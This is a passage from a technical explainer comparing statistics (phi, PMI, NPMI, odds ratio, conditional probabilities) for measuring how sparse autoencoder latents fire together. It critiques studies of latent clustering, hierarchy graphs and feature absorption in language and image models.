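Many of the clusters they examined made sense. One in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Its central latent is active in all these phrases, while other latents distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Another cluster covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but lacks "one". The dictionary has a latent that fires most strongly on "one", and its direction matches number words even better than those of the latents in the cluster, but it rarely fires together with them. Lowering the cut-off would hardly have helped, because latents that seldom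 fire together have a low Jaccard index, however similar their meanings.

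## How do the phi coefficient and pointwise mutual information correct for firing frequency?

The phi coefficient and pointwise mutual information (PMI) both compare a pair's co-firing count with its expected count. Phi uses the difference between the two counts and PMI uses their ratio, as *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) explains. For pair A the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1, so neither measure indicates an association. For pair D the difference is only about one token, but the ratio is 10,000.

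### Phi as a correlation

The Pearson correlation r works on any two lists of numbers, including lists of zeros and ones. Let x_t be 1 if latent i fires on token t and 0 if it does not, and define y_t in the same way for latent j. Phi is the Pearson correlation of these two indicators. The average of x_t is n_i/N, and x_t² equals x_t because both 0 and 1 are their own squares. The sums in the formula for r then simplify to

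Σ (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) = n_ij − n_i n_j / N

Σ (x_t − x̄)² = n_i (N − n_i) / N

Σ (y_t − ȳ)² = n_j (N − n_j) / N

The top line is the co-firing count minus the expected count. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the other two, and multiplying top and bottom by N, gives

φ = (N n_ij − n_i n_j) / √( n_i (N − n_i) n_j (N − n_j) )

Levinson uses this form. Li and colleagues, who use phi as one of several measures for clustering latents, write the numerator as the equivalent m11 m00 − m10 m01. Phi is 0 when the co-firing count equals the expected count and 1 when the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens. It is −1 only if every token activates exactly one of the two latents.

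Phi is closely related to the chi-squared statistic, the usual test of whether two yes-or-no variables are independent. For each cell of the two-by-two table, the test takes the difference between the actual and the expected count, squares it and divides by the expected count. Chi-squared is the sum of the four results. If the totals stay fixed, one extra token in the "both" cell means one fewer in each "only" cell and one more in the "neither" cell. The difference therefore has the same size, d = n_ij − n_i n_j / N, in all four cells, and the sum works out as

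χ² = d² N³ / ( n_i (N − n_i) n_j (N − n_j) ) = N φ²

So φ² = χ²/N. Phi measures how strong an association is, while chi-squared also grows with the amount of text. In a million tokens, a phi of only 0.002 gives a chi-squared of 4, just above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. Pair D's single joint firing gives a chi-squared of about 10,000, but the test is unreliable here because it assumes that expected counts are not too small, and pair D's expected joint count is 0.0001.

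For rare latents the formula has a simple approximation. N − n_i and N − n_j are then almost equal to N, and the expected count is usually negligible next to the co-firing count, which leaves

φ ≈ n_ij / √(n_i n_j)

This approximation gives 0.80 for pair B and 0.10 for pairs C and D, against exact values of 0.80, 0.0995 and 0.10. It also gives 0.10 for pair A, but the exact value is 0, so the approximation fails for the dense latents, where the correction for chance matters most.

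The approximation resembles the Dice score, but it divides the joint firings by the geometric mean of the two firing counts instead of the arithmetic mean. The two means are equal if the latents fire equally often, as in pairs B and D. Among rare latents with similar firing rates, phi therefore ranks pairs in nearly the same order as Dice and Jaccard. In pair C the arithmetic mean is 5,050 and the geometric mean is 1,000, so the Dice score is 0.02 and phi is 0.10.

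### Pointwise mutual information

Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, took PMI from information theory and used it to find words that belong together. Applied to latents, it is

PMI = log₂( n_ij / (n_i n_j / N) ) = log₂( N n_ij / (n_i n_j) )

With a base-2 logarithm, PMI is measured in bits, and each extra bit corresponds to a doubling of the ratio of co-firing count to expected count. In 44 million words of news text, "set" occurred 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times. "Off" came shortly after "set" 463 times, about 76 times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI was 6.2. The PMI of "set" and "about" was −0.6. Church and Hanks found that, very roughly, pairs with a PMI above 3 tended to be interesting.

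PMI corrects for frequency. *Collocations* (Manning and Schütze, 1999), a textbook chapter on finding set phrases, compares ten word pairs that each occurred 20 times in 14 million words of the New York Times. Raw counts can't separate these pairs, but their PMI ranges from 18.38 bits for "Ayatollah Ruhollah" to 0.29 bits for "time last". Every "Ruhollah" in the sample followed "Ayatollah", whereas "time" and "last" are so common that the pair would occur about 16 times by chance.

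Low PMI values are less useful. If two latents never fire together, the ratio is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, even if both latents are so rare that they would seldom fire together by chance. Church and Hanks describe the same problem with words. If two words each occurred ten times per million, no corpus of their time was large enough to show that they appeared together less often than expected by chance.

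PMI also depends on the number of tokens on which neither latent fires. Adding another million such tokens for pair C halves the expected count, so PMI rises by one bit, from 6.64 to 7.64. Phi only rises from 0.0995 to 0.0998.

### Why a single coincidence comes first

PMI is 0 bits for pair A, 12.97 for pair B, 6.64 for pair C and 13.29 for pair D. The logarithm preserves the order of the ratios, so pair D, which fired together once, still scores higher than pair B, which fired together 80 times.

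The highest possible PMI depends on the firing rates. Two latents can't fire together more often than the rarer one fires, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most N divided by the larger firing count. For latents that each fire on 10% of tokens, PMI can't exceed 3.32 bits, even if they always fire together. The limit is 13.29 bits for pair B and 16.61 for pair D. Pair D reached 13.29 bits with one joint firing out of a possible ten, while pair B would have needed all 100 of its possible joint firings to match that.

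Manning and Schütze describe the resulting error in word counts. They used PMI to rank ten word pairs that each occurred exactly once in the first 1,000 documents of their corpus. "Schwartz eschews" came first with 16.95 bits, and it was still first when they recalculated PMI on all 23,000 documents. "Marijuana growing", which is arguably a set phrase, now had six occurrences but ranked fifth, below four pairs that still had only one. They object that more occurrences mean more evidence, so a good measure should favour frequent pairs over rare ones, all else being equal, and PMI does the opposite.

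Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For two latents, it is the average, over the four cells of the table, of the logarithm of actual over expected count, with each cell weighted by its share of tokens. In *Pointwise HSIC*, Yokoi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) describe PMI as a single outcome's contribution to this average. PMI keeps the logarithm for the cell in which both latents fire but drops its weight, so a cell with one token can score as high as a cell with thousands.

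Some linguists multiply PMI by the joint count to give more weight to pairs that occur together often. For the example pairs this gives about 1,040 for B, 660 for C, 13 for D and 0 for A, a sensible order. But the weighted measure favours dense latents again. Suppose two latents each fire on half of a million tokens and fire together on 260,000 of them, where chance predicts 250,000. Their PMI is only 0.057 bits, but multiplying by 260,000 gives about 14,700, far above pair B. Phi for these two latents is 0.04.

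### Normalised PMI

Normalised PMI (NPMI), which Bouma proposed in 2009, divides PMI by the value it would have if the latents fired only together:

NPMI = PMI / ( −log₂(n_ij / N) )

If two latents only fire together, then n_i = n_j = n_ij and PMI equals −log₂(n_ij/N), so NPMI is 1. NPMI is 0 for independent latents and, by convention, −1 for latents that never fire together. Its denominator, −log₂(n_ij/N), is 13.61 bits for pair B, 13.29 for pair C and 19.93 for pair D.

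| Pair | Phi | PMI (bits) | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: two common latents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B**: two rare latents | 0.80 | 12.97 | 0.95 |
| **C**: a general and a specific latent | 0.0995 | 6.64 | 0.50 |
| **D**: two very rare latents | 0.10 | 13.29 | 0.67 |

NPMI puts pair B first, as phi does, but still ranks pair D above pair C. Pair D's large denominator lowers its score without cancelling its large PMI. With one joint firing in a million tokens, two latents that each fire n times have an NPMI of

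1 − 2 log(n) / log(1,000,000)

For n = 10 this is 0.67, and for n = 1 it is 1. Two latents that each fire once in the whole sample, on the same token, therefore get the highest possible score, and their phi and Jaccard index are also 1. A formula based on the four cells can fix this only if it takes the amount of evidence into account, which is why Church and Hanks ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer. NPMI is more useful when the counting units are longer and most concepts occur often enough, as in the document-level counts of Jiang and colleagues.

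Phi and PMI can rank pairs differently even when there is plenty of data. Manning and Schütze give an example from French and English versions of Canadian parliamentary debates. "House" often appears in the English sentence when the French one contains "chambre", the correct translation. It also appears when the French contains "communes", because the House of Commons is the "Chambre des communes". PMI is slightly higher for the wrong word, at 4.2 bits for "communes" and 4.1 for "chambre". Chi-squared is much higher for the right one, at 553,610 for "chambre" and 88,405 for "communes". Dividing the chi-squared values by the 897,077 sentence pairs and taking the square root gives phi values of 0.79 and 0.31.

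"House" appears in 92% of the sentence pairs containing "communes" and 87% of those containing "chambre". "Communes" is therefore a slightly better predictor of "house", and PMI measures only that. But "communes" appears in just 11% of the pairs containing "house", while "chambre" appears in 73%. Phi takes both directions into account, which suits a search for interchangeable words or latents.

### Phi's ceiling

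Phi's preference for interchangeable latents limits its value when one latent is much more common than the other. Let p be the firing rate of the rarer latent and q that of the more common one. Phi is highest if the rarer latent never fires alone, so that the joint firing rate is p. Substituting this into the formula gives

φ_max = (p − pq) / √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) ) = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

Phi's ceiling is 1 only if the two firing rates are equal. Pair C has p = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, so its ceiling is √(0.000099 / 0.009999), or 0.0995. Its phi equals that ceiling, so the sheep latent is as closely tied to the animal latent as these firing rates allow, yet phi is about the same as for pair D.

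For two rare latents with firing rates p < q, phi can't exceed roughly √(p/q) and the Jaccard index can't exceed p/q, so phi's ceiling falls more slowly as the rates diverge. If one latent fires four times as often as the other, phi can't exceed about 0.5 and Jaccard can't exceed 0.25. A phi cut-off therefore also filters by firing rate, and a cut-off of 0.2 removes every pair of rare latents whose rates differ by more than a factor of about 25, however closely linked they are.

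Phi also has a minimum, −√( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) ), which it reaches when two latents never fire together. This minimum is −0.43 if each latent fires on 30% of tokens, but only −0.0001 at the firing rates of pair B. Phi can therefore show that two dense latents exclude each other, but for two rare latents even complete exclusion gives a value close to 0, the value for independent latents.

One way around the ceiling is to divide phi by it. Both have the same denominator, which cancels, so for positive associations the result is

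φ / φ_max = (n_ij − E) / (n_min − E)

where E is the expected count and n_min is the firing count of the rarer latent. Geneticists have used the same idea since 1964, when Richard Lewontin introduced a measure called D′ for genes that tend to be inherited together. It is the overlap coefficient with a correction for chance. The correction lowers pair A's overlap from 0.10 to 0 and leaves pair B at 0.80, pair C at 1 and pair D at 0.10.

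This fixes the value for pair C but changes what the value measures. Pair C now ranks above pair B, even though pair B's latents are far closer to being interchangeable. The corrected value measures how close the rarer latent comes to firing only where the more common one does, regardless of how often the more common one fires elsewhere. Like the plain overlap coefficient, it is unreliable for latents that fire only a few times.

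### The odds ratio

The odds ratio has neither a ceiling nor a floor that depends on the firing rates. The odds that latent j fires are m11/m10 on tokens where latent i fires and m01/m00 on tokens where it does not. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

λ = (m11 m00) / (m10 m01)

The odds ratio is 1 for independent latents. Multiplying a whole row or column of the two-by-two table by a constant does not change it. Suppose the first latent of pair B fires on twice as many tokens, so that "both fire" rises from 80 to 160 and "only i" from 20 to 40. The odds ratio stays at about 200,000, but PMI falls from 12.97 to 12.12 bits and phi rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

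Williams illustrates the same point with data from a smallpox epidemic in Sheffield. About 88% of the patients had been vaccinated, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying was 2.30 bits. Adjusting the table so that half the patients were vaccinated, without changing either group's death rate, lowers the PMI to 0.87 bits. The vaccine's protective effect and the odds ratio are the same in both tables. A. W. F. Edwards argued in 1963 that any measure of association should depend only on the odds ratio.

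Phi and PMI both fail this requirement, and in opposite directions. Williams keeps the odds ratio at 16 and lowers the firing rate of both events from 50% to 0.1%. Calculating phi for the same tables gives the last column:

| Firing rate of each latent | Odds ratio | PMI (bits) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 16 | 1.64 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 16 | 2.29 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 16 | 3.64 | 0.12 |
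| 0.1% | 16 | 3.96 | 0.015 |

These five pairs have the same odds ratio, but PMI would rank the rarest pair first and phi would rank it last. At this odds ratio, two latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens fire together 15.5 times as often as expected by chance, but only about 1.6% of each latent's firings coincide with the other's.

A weakness of the odds ratio is that one nearly empty cell can determine the result. In pair C, the sheep latent never fires without the animal latent, so m01 is 0 and the odds ratio is infinite. If the sheep latent had fired alone once in its 100 firings, the odds ratio would be about 9,900.

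Yule's Y puts the odds ratio on a scale from −1 to 1:

Y = (√λ − 1) / (√λ + 1)

This removes the infinity, but it squeezes the strongest associations together:

| Pair | Phi's ceiling | Phi ÷ ceiling | Odds ratio | Yule's Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0.80 | about 200,000 | 0.996 |
| **C** | 0.0995 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 0.10 | about 12,300 | 0.98 |

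Pair D's odds ratio of 12,300 again comes from a single token. Measures that do not depend on the firing rates are no more reliable than others when the counts are small.

### Do changes in firing rate change phi?

For most pairs of latents, a change in firing rates alone can change phi, although Levinson's paper states that phi is normalised by the firing rates, so that "firing-rate changes alone cannot move it". The statement is true for independent latents, which have a phi of 0 at any firing rates, and for two latents that always fire together, which have a phi of 1.

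If the animal latent in pair C fired on 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000, phi would rise from 0.0995 to 0.32. If it fired on 40,000 tokens, phi would fall to 0.05. In all three cases, the sheep latent fires on the same 100 tokens and is fully nested in the animal latent.

Pair B shows the same effect without nesting. Suppose each latent loses half its firings at random. Each then fires on about 50 tokens, and both still fire together on about 20 of the original 80. Phi drops from 0.80 to 0.40. PMI stays at 12.97 because the co-firing count and the expected count both fall by a factor of four.

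One of Levinson's examples goes against the statement. An ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 9B had a latent for "flash" in the sense of something sudden and brief. A different training method produced a separate latent for Adobe Flash, the web software. Its phi with the original latent was only 0.173, which Levinson attributes to how rarely the software sense occurs. If the software latent fires only where the original does, the ceiling formula implies that it fires about 3% as often, since 0.173² is about 0.03.

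### Levinson's joint-training experiment

The point matters because Levinson's main result is a fall in phi. The experiment was meant to stop a single latent from covering several unrelated meanings. A small second SAE, with 1,800 latents, learns to rebuild each decoder direction of the main SAE from about eight directions of its own. The main SAE's training loss includes a penalty for every direction that is easy to rebuild this way. This should push the main SAE towards directions that are not blends of the same shared parts.

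Levinson trained the GPT-2 large SAEs, each with 20,480 latents, on 100 million tokens. Nine versions had different penalty settings, and an ordinary SAE served as the baseline. Levinson used the calibrated counts over 35 million tokens to calculate phi for all 209 million or so pairs of latents within each SAE, then averaged the absolute values. The best version's average was about 0.0021, 7.5% below the baseline of 0.00227. Five other versions were 1.5% to 4.4% below the baseline, and the three with the strongest penalty were 2.6% to 3.8% above it.

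However, the best version's reconstruction error was 9.3% higher than the ordinary SAE's. Running GPT-2 large on its reconstructed activations raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

An average phi of 0.002 can still be meaningful, because most pairs in a large dictionary are almost unrelated. About 76% of the pairs had a slightly negative phi, and the median was about −0.0005. With 64 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens, so the phi between two average latents can't go below about −0.003. The signed average was slightly positive, so the quarter of pairs with positive values contributed more than half of the average absolute value. According to Levinson, joint training mainly reduced these positive values.

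A change in firing rates is unlikely to explain much of the fall. Levinson's SAEs all average 64 active latents per token, so their average firing rate is the same by design, and the spread of firing rates across the dictionary was also similar. It remains possible, because two dictionaries can have the same mix of rare and common latents while associated latents differ more from each other in frequency in one dictionary than in the other.

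### What the t-test leaves out

Levinson compared the two averages with Welch's t-test, which scales a difference by the spread and number of values, and obtained t = −53.1. The 209 million values are not independent, because each latent belongs to 20,479 pairs, and a slight change in the tokens it fires on changes all of those pairs' values together. The probability of getting such a result by chance, which would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for independent values, therefore does not apply here.

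Even after correcting for the overlap, there is a larger problem because all the values come from just two trained SAEs. With so many pairs, a t-test would detect a difference between almost any two SAEs, including two ordinary ones trained from different random seeds. The gap matters only if it is larger than the usual difference between training runs.

Levinson answered this by independently training four more ordinary SAEs. Their average absolute phi was about 0.00215 and varied by about 0.00001. The gap between the joint SAE and the baseline is 0.00017, about 17 times that variation. This comparison is much better evidence than the t-test because it treats each training run as one observation.

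The repeated runs also make the effect look smaller. The baseline of 0.00227 does not seem typical of the four runs, because it is 0.00012 above their average, about twelve times their variation. The joint SAE's value is 7.5% below the baseline but only about 2% below that average. This smaller gap of 0.00005 is still about five times the variation between runs. However, all four runs were ordinary SAEs, so they don't measure how much joint training varies between runs.

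Levinson also tested whether the latents had become easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a judge model used the description to tell genuine examples from altered ones. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. The average was 0.248 for the joint SAE and 0.230 for the ordinary one, an increase of 7.6%. This evidence is useful because the score does not depend on phi. But when Levinson matched the latents of the two SAEs by direction, the joint SAE's latent scored higher in only 51.6% of the pairs. On Gemma 2 9B, the same penalty settings raised the score by 8.6%, but changes in phi across settings were small and mixed. Levinson treats the Gemma results as tentative because the SAEs had not finished training and the phi values came from only 5 million tokens.

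### Did the meanings separate?

Phi values can also be used to check Levinson's examples of latents that split into separate meanings. If a latent splits cleanly into parts that never fire together, the square of each part's phi with the original is at most about that part's share of the original's firings, so the squares should add up to no more than about 1. For "let", the joint SAE has separate latents for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic and permission. Their phi values with the original latent are 0.692, 0.486 and 0.435, and the squares add up to 0.90, which is compatible with a clean split.

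The "cookies" latent in Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, has a phi of 0.741 with the new latent for food and 0.875 with one of the new latents for web privacy, and the squares of these values add up to 1.31. Any three correlations constrain one another, so if all the counts come from the same tokens, the phi between the food and web latents must be at least 0.32, which means they often fire together. For the same reason, the two new latents for "too", one for "excessively" and one for "also", must have a phi of at least 0.14. The descriptions of these latents suggest separate meanings, but their firings overlap, perhaps because each still fires weakly on the other's meaning.

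## When are conditional firing probabilities the better measure?

Phi and the other symmetric measures give a pair of latents one number, so they can't express that the sheep latent depends on the animal latent and not the other way round. The conditional firing probability has a separate value for each direction:

P(i fires given j) = n_ij / n_j

P(j fires given i) = n_ij / n_i

In pair C, P(animal given sheep) is 1 and P(sheep given animal) is 0.01. In each of the other three pairs, the two latents fire equally often, so the two probabilities are equal. They are 0.10 for pairs A and D and 0.80 for pair B.

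The symmetric measures combine the two conditional probabilities into one number. The Dice score is their harmonic mean, and for rare latents phi is approximately their geometric mean. Pair C's probabilities of 1 and 0.01 have the same geometric mean as pair D's 0.10 and 0.10, so phi is nearly the same for both pairs. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two probabilities. It is a possible alternative to NPMI as a single score, but it is 1 both for nested latents and for latents that always fire together.

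Conditional probabilities are useful for arranging latents from general to specific. When a latent for a special case fires, the latent for the general concept should almost always fire too, so the probability that an animal latent fires given that a sheep latent fires should be near 1. For near-duplicates, the Jaccard index or phi is simpler.

### The base rate

Like the overlap coefficient, a conditional probability has no fixed chance level. If a latent fires on half of all tokens, its probability of firing given that any unrelated latent fires is about 0.5, so we have to compare the conditional probability with the latent's overall firing rate, or base rate.

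The same problem arises in the analysis of shopping baskets, where conditional probability is called confidence. *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* (2025) gives an example with five baskets, in which both of the baskets that contain milk also contain bread. The confidence of bread given milk is therefore 1. It would also be 1 if all five baskets contained bread, but then we would learn nothing about bread from knowing that a basket contained milk. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) gives an example with planets. Half of the planets near the Sun have no moon and half have one, so given that a planet is near the Sun, both outcomes have a confidence of 0.5. But only a quarter of all planets have no moon, so being near the Sun doubles a planet's chance of having no moon and lowers its chance of having one.

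One standard correction divides the conditional probability by the base rate, and the other subtracts the base rate:

ratio = P(i fires given j) / P(i fires)

difference = P(i fires given j) − P(i fires)

The ratio, which basket analysts call lift, equals N n_ij / (n_i n_j). That is the quantity inside the logarithm of PMI, and it is the same in both directions, so dividing by the base rate loses the asymmetry again. The difference keeps it:

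| Case | P(i given j) | Base rate of i | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair C, from sheep to animal | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Pair C, from animal to sheep | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Latent i fires on half of all tokens, unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent i fires on half of all tokens, j nested in it | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Latent i is rare and fires on 5% of j's tokens | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 500 | 0.05 |

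The ratio is highest in the last row, even though i is absent from 95% of j's firings, so the difference is better for finding implications. The difference can be at most 1 minus the base rate. When j is the rarer latent, dividing the difference by this maximum gives the chance-corrected overlap coefficient, which geneticists call D′.

Researchers can also measure the base rate directly. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) examines whether latents persist through a document. For each latent, it takes the share of pairs of neighbouring text chunks in which the latent fires in both, then subtracts the same share for pairs of chunks of matching length from different documents. The paper calls the result a lift, although it is a difference. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses conditional probabilities without any correction. It rescales a latent's probabilities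 with all other latents so that they add up to 1, then computes the entropy, which is high if the latent fires with many others about equally often. Dense latents appear in nearly every latent's list and make latents look more alike. This does less harm here than it would in a graph, because the entropy describes the whole list rather than any one pair.

Correcting for how often a latent fires matters less when the cut-off is high. An unrelated latent reaches a conditional probability of 0.9 only if it fires on about 90% of tokens, and a typical dictionary has only a handful of such latents. At a cut-off of 0.3, every latent that fires on more than 30% of tokens would look like a parent of almost every other latent.

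### Sufficiency and necessity between layers

Balcells and colleagues made early use of conditional probabilities in their 2024 study of GPT-2 small. On 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, they computed two, sufficiency and necessity, for latents in neighbouring layers, alongside the Pearson correlation and the Jaccard index. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier-layer latent's firings on which the later-layer latent also fires. Necessity is the share of the later-layer latent's firings on which the earlier-layer latent also fires. All of these measures except the Pearson correlation use the 20% firing threshold.

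To check whether their sample was large enough, they recomputed the Pearson correlations on 100 million tokens, and the values changed by only 0.00019 on average. Nearly all the correlations are close to zero in either sample, so the few strong ones could have changed much more without noticeably affecting this average.

One study used the Pearson correlation to measure how many latents continue from one layer to the next, with a cut-off of 0.95 chosen by judging example pairs by hand. A latent for "panic" had a close counterpart in each of the first six layers. But more than half of the latents had no such counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

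The conditional probabilities can also link one latent to two others. If a later latent has a necessity of 0.99 with each of two earlier latents, at least 98% of its firings occur where both earlier latents fire. Balcells and colleagues searched for later latents with exactly two such neighbours at 0.999 or above. One fires on mentions of Estonia, and its neighbours respond to the Baltic region and to place names, especially Estonian ones. Another fires on lamb, and its neighbours respond to animals, particularly sheep, and to the word "Lamb". They describe these patterns as resembling an AND gate. Using sufficiency, they also found patterns that resemble an OR gate, such as a latent for the word "Life" that fires wherever either of two narrower latents does. One covers organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other covers terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

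Each pattern meets only half the definition of a logic gate. High necessity means that the Estonia latent fires only where both neighbours fire, but an AND gate would also fire wherever both of them do. Checking that takes a three-way count, which gives the share of the neighbours' joint firings on which the Estonia latent is active. Similarly, the "Life" latent may fire where neither of its neighbours does. A cut-off of 0.999 is also less exact than it looks, because a latent with fewer than 1,000 firings passes only if it has no exceptions, and one with 20 firings can do that quite easily.

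The researchers compared groups of three latents found with each measure and judged by eye, without a score, that sufficiency and necessity gave groups with more clearly related meanings than the Pearson correlation and the Jaccard index did. They relied on descriptions written by GPT-3.5, which were sometimes wrong. For example, the description of a latent that fires on the words "pad" and "pads" mentioned padding and cushioning. Groups built on necessity also showed latents becoming more specialised in later layers. A latent in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court.

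Firing together does not prove that the earlier latent causes the later one to fire, so the researchers tested some pairs by intervention. They set the earlier latent to zero, left the rest of the activation vector unchanged and measured how much the later latent's activation changed. For all four measures, pairs with higher scores showed larger effects on average, and the relationship was weakest for the Jaccard index. But switching off one latent at a time can miss causes. If two earlier latents both drive a later one, as in the OR-like patterns, removing only one may not change the later latent's activation on tokens where both fire.

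Deng and colleagues later switched whole sets of linked latents on and off, which avoids part of that problem. Other researchers have since used conditional probabilities to build hierarchies within a single dictionary.

### Building a hierarchy graph

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE on small image patches and looked for general and specific latents. They weighted the conditional probability by the specific latent's activation strength. For a general latent i and a specific latent j, they divided the sum of j's activations on patches where both fire by the sum of j's activations on all patches.

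Suppose a sheep latent fires at strength 10 on 80 patches, always with the animal latent, and at strength 1 on 20 patches without it. The ordinary conditional probability of the animal latent given the sheep latent is 0.80. Weighting each patch by the sheep latent's strength gives 800/820, or 0.98, because the exceptions are weak. The weighting is useful if a latent fires more weakly where its meaning is less clear, but a few strong exceptions can also pull the value down.

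*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026) applies this weighted probability to SAEs for three image encoders. Most of the dictionaries have 6,144 latents. The researchers build the graph as follows:

1. They run 500,000 images through the SAE, keep the 64 strongest activations and count each positive one as a firing.
2. They discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 images.
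3. They draw an edge from latent i to latent j if the weighted probability of i given j is at least 0.9.
4. They remove small separate groups, and any latent that is a parent to 5% of the dictionary or more, which is about 307 latents.
5. They delete redundant edges. If animal leads to sheep and sheep leads to lamb, the direct edge from animal to lamb goes.

Step 2 is there because conditional probabilities, like the overlap coefficient, are unreliable for rarely active latents. If a latent fires on only three images, an unrelated latent that is active on half of all images has a one-in-eight chance of being active on all three. If the first latent fires on 20 images, the unrelated one has to be active on at least 18 of them, ignoring the weights, and the chance of that is about one in 5,000.

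Step 4 corrects for base rates. A latent that is nearly always active passes the 0.9 cut-off with almost every other latent, so it has too many children and step 4 removes it. In step 5, a chain of edges is weaker than a direct edge. For example, if 90% of lamb firings come with sheep and 90% of sheep firings come with animal, those lamb firings may all be among the 10% of sheep firings without animal.

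With a matching-pursuit SAE, the conditional-probability graph was empty for the CLIP encoder, and for a Gemma 4 model it was either empty or a single parent with its children. This kind of SAE chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution and looks for the best match to what remains. Once it has subtracted "animal", little of the animal direction is left, so it is unlikely to choose another latent pointing in a similar direction. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), such a dictionary can contain closely aligned latents as long as they do not fire on the same input. A measure of joint firing will not link those latents. Replacing the conditional probability with a similarity of activation strengths produced a graph for CLIP, but its children were, if anything, more general than their parents.

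The other SAEs gave larger graphs. For CLIP, the graph of an ordinary TopK SAE included about a third of the dictionary. Most graphs had only two levels. Only one design, which trains the same dictionary at several sparsity levels at once, reliably produced deeper ones. That design grouped birds under a common parent and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under one "pool" latent, probably because CLIP learns from captions.

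The researchers also measured the reverse direction, as the share of a parent's firings on which at least one of its children fires. This is more informative than P(sheep given animal), which will be low if there are a hundred kinds of animal. In the ordinary TopK SAE, parents seldom fired with any of their children. They conclude that SAEs contain latents that fit into sensible hierarchies but follow them inconsistently when they fire. Because their graph relies on conditional probabilities alone, they leave open how best to extract one.

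### Parents that share no meaning with their children

An edge in such a graph can be wrong even with a conditional probability of 1, because the two latents may share no concept. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Most of the interpretable, less frequent latents compared with it fired only where it did. Correcting for the base rate does not remove these false edges, because the latents are statistically dependent. The conditional probability of 1 is 0.80 above the base rate and 5 times as large.

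Weak activations cause a second kind of error. Another latent responds to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", and it had three children under the conditional probability measure. Two responded to more specific expressions of time. The third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent was only weakly active.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They train a probe, a simple classifier on activation vectors, to recognise where the child latent fires. They take the probe's direction to represent the child's concept and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with it. The time latent aligned well with the probes for its two proper children and poorly with the probe for the political latent. Direction alone isn't enough either, because for a child latent about Monday, a latent for prefixes such as "Mon"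 and "Poly" aligned with the probe slightly better than the time latent did.

### When the general latent stays silent

The opposite error is a missing edge between two nested concepts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired there instead, and its decoder direction included a component of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent replaces the general one on its own tokens.

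The sparsity penalty causes this. One latent that carries both meanings can reconstruct "short" as well as two separate latents can, with one firing instead of two. In a small artificial model, Chanin and colleagues made a general concept appear on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned a general latent that fired only when the specific concept was absent.

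At those rates, the general concept is present on 250,000 of every million tokens, and the specific one on 50,000 of those. Each row of the table assumes a different amount of absorption, but the specific latent fires on all 50,000 of its tokens in every row.

| Specific tokens on which the general latent is silent | General latent fires | Both fire | P(general given specific) | Jaccard | Phi | Total firings |
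|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 300,000 |
| Half | 225,000 | 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 275,000 |
| All | 200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 250,000 |

The concepts are fully nested in every row, yet the conditional probability falls from 1 to 0 and phi turns negative. A cut-off of 0.9 removes the edge when the general latent fails to fire on more than 10% of the tokens where the specific latent fires. We can't tell from the graphs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* how many parents are missing for this reason, because the cut-off removed those pairs.

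Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the general concept vary in strength, its latent fired at 1.00 on its own but at only 0.22 or 0.12 when the specific concept was present, and at 0 in the weakest case. A threshold of zero would count both weak firings, but a threshold of 0.2 would miss the one at 0.12. The June 2026 study found a related pattern among the edges that survived. In many groups, the parent's activation fell as its children's rose, which the researchers call soft absorption.

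Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. A conditional probability may therefore be lower in one SAE than in another only because of how the two were trained, not because of how the model relates the concepts.

### Why a better statistic would not help

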